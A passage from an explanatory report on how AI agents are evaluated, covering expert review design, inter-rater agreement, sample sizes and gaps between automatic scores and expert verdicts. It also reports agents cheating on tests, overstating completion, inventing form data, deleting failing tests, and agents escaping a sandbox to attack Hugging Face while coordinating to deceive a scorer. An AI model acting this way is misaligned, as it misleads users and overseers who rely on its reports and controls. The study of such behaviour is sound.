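The estimates are imprecise because there were only 25 scenarios. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it is uncertain how it ranks against Gemini 4 Neon, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so outsiders can't easily check them. The rates don't measure how much cheating has raised any model's benchmark scores, but a buyer could still use them to decide how closely to check an agent's work.

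AISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its own hacking tasks, and every one tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and believes undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

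Cheating can also harm people outside the test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### One long run, read closely

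Evaluators can also study a single run in depth. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation when the agent does a long, messy task in a real setting and people judge it mainly by reading the logs. They asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the certificates, forms and review involved in publishing than in the programming.

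The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded only a pass.

People had to step in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or to technical failures outside the agent's control, such as a crash in the scaffold. The researchers acknowledge that counting the crash this way was a judgement call. The fifth intervention was the agent's fault, because it lost track of login details it had already received.

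The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. Nobody noticed the invented number during the run. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had visible formatting errors, so approval is a weak sign of quality.

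The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without prompting, it reorganised its work and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Someone who saw only the total would overestimate how much publishing an app this way needs to cost, because most of the total came from inefficient waiting.

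One success, like a developer's demonstration, doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Results can also vary more between runs than between agents, so a single run isn't enough to rank models. This run also didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections. The researchers published the complete logs, so others can at least check how the researchers interpreted them.

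### When an agent says it has finished

An agent usually ends its work with a message about what it has done. This message is a self-assessment, and an evaluator should treat it as cautiously as a developer's score of its own system.

In *Building to the Test*, for example, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of the company's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and one GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table for a different web framework. The agents had to deliver it as a library, a package of code that other programmers could reuse. The researchers scored the result with 222 tests of its behaviour. These tests needed something on a screen to operate, so the researchers ran them on a small demonstration app that was supposed to use the library.

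In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but they couldn't see the tests' code. One agent never ran them, and its library passed 161. The remaining 11 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of these, the agent had written some of the tested features directly into the demonstration app, and the library's own versions were unused or missing. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

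The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled the library's resizing code in one of the seven runs, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a run where the app did use the library, the same change caused 12 of the 29 tests to fail.

Several of these agents nonetheless announced that the library was complete, and listed features it didn't contain. One of their transcripts showed a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe." Even when the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, the GPT-5.5 agent built to the tests in two of three attempts. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents didn't tamper with them, but the customer still wouldn't have had a working library. The study covers only one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the behaviour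 is.

False reports also occur in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a model judge to search about 8,600 coding sessions for agents that overstated their success. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. Severe cases made up 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% of those at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. These rates exclude milder exaggeration, and Zhang designed the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases.

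When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't reliably admit to them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their visible reasoning was also unreliable, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

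The record of an agent's actions has been more reliable than its statements. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the documented incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. That is encouraging, but the list would probably miss any incident in which an agent had erased the evidence.

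## How expert review of agent outputs is designed

A transcript can show that a research agent opened every paper it cites, but a buyer also needs to know whether a specialist would accept the report. The verdict depends on which experts the organisers choose, what they show them, what they ask them and how they handle disagreements. OpenAI described all of these decisions in detail for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

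### Who counts as an expert

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, accepted only people with at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of recognition or promotion. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. About one in ten were accepted, and the average expert had 14 years' experience. OpenAI paid at least $40 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues state that pay did not depend on how the models performed. None of these researchers graded any work or supplied human work for comparison.

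Other teams used different criteria to choose reviewers. For *JobBench*, a benchmark of office tasks, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) recruited experts through Prolific, a site for research participants, and Upwork, a freelance marketplace where they required a job success rate above 90%. That rate reflects client satisfaction more than expertise. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had volunteer developers review code using a structured questionnaire. They also describe an earlier study in which a single master's student rated every solution. Any of these reviews could appear in a headline as "human evaluation", so the reviewers' qualifications are worth checking.

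Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that choosing the experts is probably the most important decision in an evaluation. The company recommends well-known people who have a reputation to lose, and a mix of backgrounds. To judge an answer about a disputed military strike, for example, it would combine a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic, because each may catch distortions that the others miss. Forum AI offers expert evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Mixing backgrounds is still sensible, but fame is a poor guide to how carefully someone will review an agent's output.

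### Who writes the tasks

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by their economic weight. It took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. That gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn a Word file and some screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations.

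Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work. At least three people reviewed every task. OpenAI's models also screened the drafts, but the writers could ignore the models' suggestions. Published comparisons use a public "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes three groups of experts, one to write the tasks, one to do them and one to grade the results. But Patwardhan and colleagues treat the human deliverable as part of the task, which suggests that the person who wrote the request usually supplied that deliverable too. That would give the human side an advantage, since the writer knew exactly what the request meant.

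In other ways, the tasks suit a model. They leave out physical work, proprietary software, conversations with colleagues and knowledge people pick up on the job. Each request also contains all the necessary context, which is rare in an office. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

Li and colleagues criticise GDPval for giving agents material that someone has already sorted. In a GDPval task for reporters, the agent produces an edited article from a prepared packet of sources, while in the JobBench equivalent it must cross-check water-quality data from several years before writing anything, though neither benchmark measures a whole job. JobBench also starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties they would like to delegate. An agent could do well on the work that earns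 the most money and badly on the work people want to delegate, so a buyer needs to know which of the two a benchmark covers.

### What the experts are asked to decide

In GDPval, a grader who works in the relevant occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and writes a justification. Hiding the labels, known as blinding, keeps the grader's opinion of AI or of a particular company from affecting the ranking.

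The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's work to the human's. GDPval's leaderboard also reports wins plus ties, as Epoch AI notes, and this figure is always at least as high. If graders call 10% of comparisons a tie, two equally good workers each get 55% on wins plus ties, so a score of 50% means the model is slightly behind. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half the tasks", which a later version corrected to "just under half".

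Comparisons suit tasks that can be done well in many ways, but they don't show whether either output is usable. OpenAI asked other experts to review a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human work. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. They thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's in 23% of cases. They considered the remaining 48% or so acceptable but weaker than the human's.

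Based on these ratings, GPT-5 could score 39% or roughly 82%, depending on whether graders had to prefer its work to a professional's or only find it usable. Its win rate was 39%. If all its winning deliverables were acceptable, and so were 71% of the rest, then about 82% of its work was acceptable.

Asking experts to accept or reject each output measures usability directly. Much real work is checked the same way, for instance when the maintainer of a software project decides whether to merge a change. But each expert applies their own standard of what is good enough, with no second deliverable to compare against.

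A rubric makes the standard explicit. Li and colleagues wrote an average of 35.6 pass-or-fail criteria for each JobBench task and grouped them into chains. An agent gets credit for a chain only if it passes every criterion in it, so a correct figure earns nothing if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Under this strict rule, an agent that passes each of four criteria 90% of the time, independently, will complete the chain only 66% of the time. The best JobBench score was 45.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't contradict the 80.3% wins or ties that OpenAI reported for the same model on GDPval, because the tasks and scoring differ.

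Rubric writers also have to anticipate what matters. Unlike an expert who compares two reports, a grader who keeps to the rubric can't object to a mistake that nobody foresaw. Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which several agents' attempts together passed more than 90% of the rubrics. This removed impossible criteria, but it probably also removed some sound tasks that were too hard for the agents of the time.

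### What a verdict costs

GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86, using median wages, and acknowledge that experts this experienced would probably cost more. A professional took 404 minutes, worth $361, to do the task.

OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. This design shows how much a model's work varies between attempts and how much experts differ in grading the same attempt. Across 220 tasks, it comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. At 109 minutes and $86 each, they would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The real cost may have been lower, because a grader who already knows a task should need less time to grade another attempt at it.

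Reviewing time also matters to customers. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals did, or in roughly four and a half minutes. Suppose a professional checks each deliverable and redoes the 61% that don't beat human work. The speed-up is then

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12.

A 90-fold advantage shrinks to 12%, mainly because some of the work has to be redone. Checking the work accounts for most of the remaining reduction. The calculation is too pessimistic for a customer who can use work that is acceptable but not better than a professional's.

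### When two experts disagree

Suppose two experts judge the same 100 reports, without consulting each other.

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Expert A rejects | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 reports, so their raw agreement is 75%. But some of that would happen even if they never read the reports. If A accepted 55% at random and B accepted 50% at random, both would accept 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% and both would reject 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts filled:

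κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.5 "moderate", though the boundaries of such labels are arbitrary.

This agent's acceptance rate therefore depends on how the experts' verdicts are counted. Expert A accepts 55% of its reports and expert B accepts 50%, while 40% are accepted by both and 65% by at least one. A developer who chooses the counting rule after seeing the verdicts can raise the score from 40% to 65%.

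The two experts are about equally strict, so they disagree mostly about which reports are good. Someone should read the 25 disputed reports to find out why. If the experts interpreted "acceptable" differently, the organisers can clarify the instructions and have them judge a new batch. If one of them missed an error, pointing it out should resolve the disagreement. Sometimes specialists have different standards, in which case the evaluation should report the range of their judgements rather than a compromise.

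A third expert can help if the disagreement comes from mistakes. If every report has a correct verdict, and the experts are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, agreement on 75% of reports implies that each expert is right about 85% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. The gain will be smaller if the experts were trained the same way and overlook the same things. Organisers can also let the experts discuss a dispute or ask a senior colleague to decide, but they should record the independent verdicts first, because one confident person can sway a discussion.

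Kappa is especially useful when nearly all outputs pass. If two experts each accept 90 of 100 reports and agree on 90, kappa is only 0.44, because they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. An evaluator of the research agent with the 92% score could therefore report 90% agreement between experts even though they often disagree about which reports are bad.

GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two identical verdicts as full agreement, and a tie against a win or a loss as half. They did not use kappa because they considered it less suited to ordered scores (loss, tie, win), although weighted versions of kappa exist for such scores. Chance agreement on GDPval's measure is at least 50%, so 71% corresponds to no more than about 0.42 after correcting for chance. The experts agreed most about the weakest models, but chance can explain part of that. GPT-4o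 won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of verdicts.

In GDPval, OpenAI averaged the experts' verdicts rather than trying to settle individual disagreements. Averaging is reasonable for an overall win rate, but it is less useful for anyone who needs to know whether a particular deliverable was good, for instance as ground truth for checking another grader.

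OpenAI built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50% in both cases, the automated grader's agreement beyond chance is about three-quarters of the experts'. OpenAI still recommends human grading.

### How many outputs to review

Now suppose a single expert accepts 18 of 20 reports. The simplest formula for a 95% interval gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and is more reliable for small samples. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of reports and z = 1.96, it is

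(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 20, this gives 0.836 ± 0.137, or roughly 70% to 97%, so an agent that gets 18 out of 20 right could easily have a true success rate of 80%.

| Reports reviewed | Accepted | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

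If the expert keeps accepting 90% of reports, the interval will exclude 80% after about 62 reports, 42 more than the original 20. But an agent with a true acceptance rate of 90% will score below 90% about half the time. So to have an 80% chance of showing that such an agent beats an 80% standard, the evaluator needs about 108 reports, 88 more than the original 20.

Comparing two agents takes more reviews because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent that scores 90% from one that scores 80%, the expert needs to review about 200 reports from each. At GDPval's $86 per review, those 400 reviews would cost about $34,000. Giving both agents the same questions can greatly reduce the number of reviews. In the best case, where the weaker agent also fails every question the stronger one fails, about 80 questions are enough.

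These figures assume that the expert is always right. If experts are right only 85% of the time, as in the example with a kappa of 0.5, agents with true rates of 90% and 80% will appear to have rates of about 78% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the evaluator needs about 590 reports from each agent instead of 200. Clearer instructions that make experts more accurate can therefore save more money than they cost.

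Collecting more verdicts on the same tasks doesn't make up for having too few tasks. The margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% in GDPval would be about 2.2 points if all 1,980 comparisons per model were independent, and about 6.6 points if the nine verdicts on each task always matched. The actual margin is somewhere in between. Results for a single occupation are much less certain, because five tasks can't represent everything that lawyers or nurses do at a computer.

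An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually spend it on new tasks to estimate an overall success rate. Having several experts review each output makes more sense when each verdict needs to be reliable.

### Slow graders, polished work and recognisable style

Szych and Schwerk found few studies in which people evaluated model-written code, and they suggest that recruiting reviewers and running the experiments takes too long. Evaluators can save time by having one expert judge everything and a second judge only a sample. They can also let a model do most of the grading, but then they have to check its grading.

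Experts also get tired and may start to skim. OpenAI monitored how long its contributors took, and reviewers flagged careless work. But it let contributors decide how much to do in one session, did not randomise the order of items, and occasionally paid bonuses for working faster, subject to quality checks. Randomising the order would at least keep fatigue from affecting one model more than another. Evaluators can also repeat a few outputs that the grader has already judged, without saying so. If the verdicts change, the grader is either tired or unsure, and the evaluators learn how far to trust the grader's other verdicts.

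A harder problem is that polish may sway graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that models did much better on GDPval when the deliverable was a formatted file. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint presentations and 46% on PDFs, far above its rate on plain text. The Decoder thinks layout probably influenced the graders. That is plausible, but plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

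An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. They told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, especially their formatting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also told GPT-5 to check for correctness and write concisely, so formatting may not account for the whole gain. A client would also be right to reject a PDF full of black squares, since appearance misleads only when it makes up for bad content.

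Graders may also miss errors in the content. In their written justifications, they mentioned factual errors in only 2% to 3% of the deliverables from four leading models. The models may seldom have got facts wrong, but a grader who spends 109 minutes on work that took nearly seven hours can't recheck everything. Evaluators can reduce the risk of missed errors by asking for separate scores for accuracy and presentation, or by listing in advance the figures and sources that a grader must verify, as JobBench's rubrics do.

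Finally, blinding fails if graders can recognise which work came from a machine. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style alone. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Rewriting all the work in one house style would hide some of these signs, but it would also change the presentation that the experts are supposed to judge. It takes less work to ask graders, after they give a verdict, which deliverable they think came from a machine. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the evaluator can compare the verdicts of graders who guessed right with those of graders who guessed wrong. Recognition could bias the result in either direction, since some professionals distrust AI and others are impressed by it.

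### What GDPval's experts can't fix

OpenAI's expert graders have no stake in which model wins, so their scores avoid one common weakness of developers' evaluations. A competitor's model ranked first in the initial results, which is also evidence against crude favouritism.

OpenAI still chose the occupations, screened the experts, ran the models and published the results. It ran its own models through its API, with web search, a code tool and extra software installed, and ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' apps. Patwardhan and colleagues say they used the apps to get the best performance from the competing models. That reason may be sound, but the graders saw only the finished work, so they couldn't correct for any unfairness in the setup.

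Scores have risen quickly since then. DQ India's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities* reports 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2, and a later conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues gives about 74% for the best model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement did not state who graded the work.

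These appear to be the latest scores OpenAI has published from comparisons with human work. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported GDPval-AA, the model-graded version run by Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 254 points above GPT-5.5's, which implies that the grader would prefer Sol's work about 81% of the time. The September results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included neither version.

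By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order is uncertain. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing another model's rating at 1600. The ratings therefore measure how models compare with one another, but not how often a professional would prefer a model's work to a colleague's.

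## How expert verdicts differ from automatic scores

A test program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, and a model grader can rank agents on GDPval-AA without any professional reading their work. To check whether these scores reflect how much of the work a customer could use, evaluators have to show the same work to experts. METR has done this twice with code, and the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance jobs, has done it with design and media work. Each time, the experts accepted much less than the automatic score suggested.

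### Eighteen issues in 2025

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold on 18 issues from two of the open-source projects in METR's productivity trial. The issues had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests the programmers had written for their solutions, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time (±19 points).

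METR's staff then read 15 submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project's official code without substantial extra work.

Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing faults. One of them didn't do its main job correctly. But four is a very small sample. If half of all test-passing submissions were fit to merge, four chosen at random would still all be unfit one time in 16.

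These submissions still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a human had taken on the average issue. METR calls this estimate very rough. Both projects are large and mature, with strict rules about documentation and style, and a smaller project might have accepted more of them.

### What maintainers would merge

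In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest of which was Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

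The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they usually do, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents because missing tests were the most common fault in the 2025 submissions that had passed.

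As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before. They accepted only about 68% of them but rated them, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have disagreed with the earlier decisions mostly about finishing touches.

Without an adjustment, a model whose work was as good as the human patches would score only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

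0.34 / 0.68 = 50%.

The automatic score needs no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

The models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, while maintainers would have merged about 21%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was just over 30%, on average 24.2 points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

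The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. A 95% interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Dividing by any value in that interval still leaves a gap of 17 to 30 points. Maintainers may also accept some bad patches by mistake, which the division doesn't correct, and in that case the real gap is larger. On the other hand, they may have recognised some of the human patches as code already in their project, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large.

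METR also tried a softer standard in case the maintainers had been too strict. It counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The 31 patches that failed the tests came from 27 issues, and METR found that the tests had rejected valid work in only one of those issues. That rate is lower than OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark would suggest, but 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate as high as 18%. METR found similar results when it corrected for the rate it had measured.

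METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, which would mean that the gap is growing. The evidence for this is weak, because the result isn't statistically significant at the 5% level and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

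METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise. Human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and try again, so the study doesn't compare agents and people under equal conditions. METR also doesn't claim the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The result applies most directly to someone who wants to use an agent's first attempt.

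### Epoch AI's own work

In the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tested whether agents can do the work of its own staff. The reports don't include both an automatic score and an expert verdict for the same output, but they show how models with similar benchmark results compare when users judge them.

In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

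Epoch graded the models' work against a rubric of what it expects from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

At that level a task still counts as failed, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the same work from an employee. A person has to find the faults before anyone can fix them, and the faults can be serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such an experiment could satisfy most of a rubric and still reach an unusable conclusion.

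As with JobBench's chains of criteria, an agent can have a fair average score and still rarely succeed completely. An agent that met each of ten rubric items 65% of the time, independently, would meet all ten in about 1.3% of attempts. In practice, the items aren't equally hard. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. An agent that always fails the same hard item will never complete the task, however high its average score is.

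Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

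In October the index had been misleading in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on it by 169 to 166, but the two tied on Epoch's tasks. A buyer using the index to choose between the leading models would have expected a difference in October and none in November.

These tests are small, however. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, a 17-point lead amounts to less than two tasks, and with a single attempt at each, luck could easily affect the result. The rubric also reflects what one research institute wants, and another employer might accept a chart that Epoch's designers would reject.

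### What a paying client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professionals on Upwork had completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs, sound effects and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median of 11.5 hours' work and $200 per project. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client.

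Three evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and vote on whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this means little when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree on 94% of them.

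When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, more than six times as high, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 12% to 21%. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after these tests.

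Some reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the others.

Better models account for only part of the increase, because the set-up improved too. The new agents could operate more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. They could spend $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, while earlier agents could spend $30.

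Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team set the judge's strictness so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' rate, then applied the same judge to two newer models.

| Agents | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
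|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated how much of the new work was acceptable. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why. A client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still poor at using 3D software.

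Epoch AI's review of the Remote Labor Index labels the benchmark "Not enough info". The builders keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so outsiders can't check whether the briefs are clear and the evaluators' decisions are fair.

### What explains the gap

In coding, expert verdicts differ from automatic scores largely because tests check what a program does, while a maintainer also has to read it and keep it working for years. In the March study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models at code quality. The maintainers also rejected some test-passing patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, so the tests had missed functional failures as well as poor style.

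Checking more things won't necessarily bring automatic scores closer to expert verdicts. RLI's automated judge could look at everything a client would see, but it lacked the skill to inspect the work properly and accepted more than twice as much of the newer models' work as people did.

Unstated rules may also explain some of the agents' failures, but they can't explain all of them. A GitHub issue, for example, rarely describes the kind of code a project prefers. Still, METR considered the 2025 issues solvable without private knowledge, since both projects discuss everything in public and document their rules. Epoch gave the models many examples of its graphic style, but Fable 5.1 didn't work out what they had in common and produced a cluttered chart with too much information. Maintainers also turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, so even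 an agent that understood the rules perfectly shouldn't be expected to have every patch accepted.

The lack of feedback is harder to assess, because most of these tests allowed only one submission. Upwork's UpBench, a 2025 benchmark built from jobs that its clients paid for, allowed a second try. Freelancers marked each agent's work against a list of acceptance criteria and commented on what was wrong. The agents completed more of the jobs after revising, which suggests that some rejected work is fairly close to acceptable. But the freelancer's time adds to the cost, and a customer without the right expertise couldn't give the same comments.

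A second agent can provide some of the criticism. In RLI's July tests, a critic agent reviewed each deliverable like a demanding client, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results but doesn't say by how much. The method also depends on the critic's judgment, and in Epoch's November test the models preferred their own output to better human work.

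The age of the models also matters, because the newest model METR tested came out in September 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since then. They were already improving within the study. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and code quality then improved from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Epoch's results also suggest improvement, but only for one family of models. If the October and November tasks were equally hard, Claude Fable gained 17 points in a few weeks, while OpenAI's Astra gained none.

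As agents have improved, their errors of execution have decreased most clearly. Scale AI describes an agent that was asked in 2025 to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. It ignored the client's picture and submitted two new rings that didn't match each other. In 2026, Fable 5 produced a much better 3D design for a similar job, but the prongs were too crudely rounded for professional work. Errors of judgement, such as misreading a failed experiment or obscuring the main point of a chart, have been more persistent. Automatic scores have also risen, so these improvements don't show that the gap between those scores and expert verdicts has narrowed.

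Agents did about as well on RLI projects that took a professional many hours as on short ones, so project length doesn't seem to explain the low acceptance rates. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Work that experts accept or prefer

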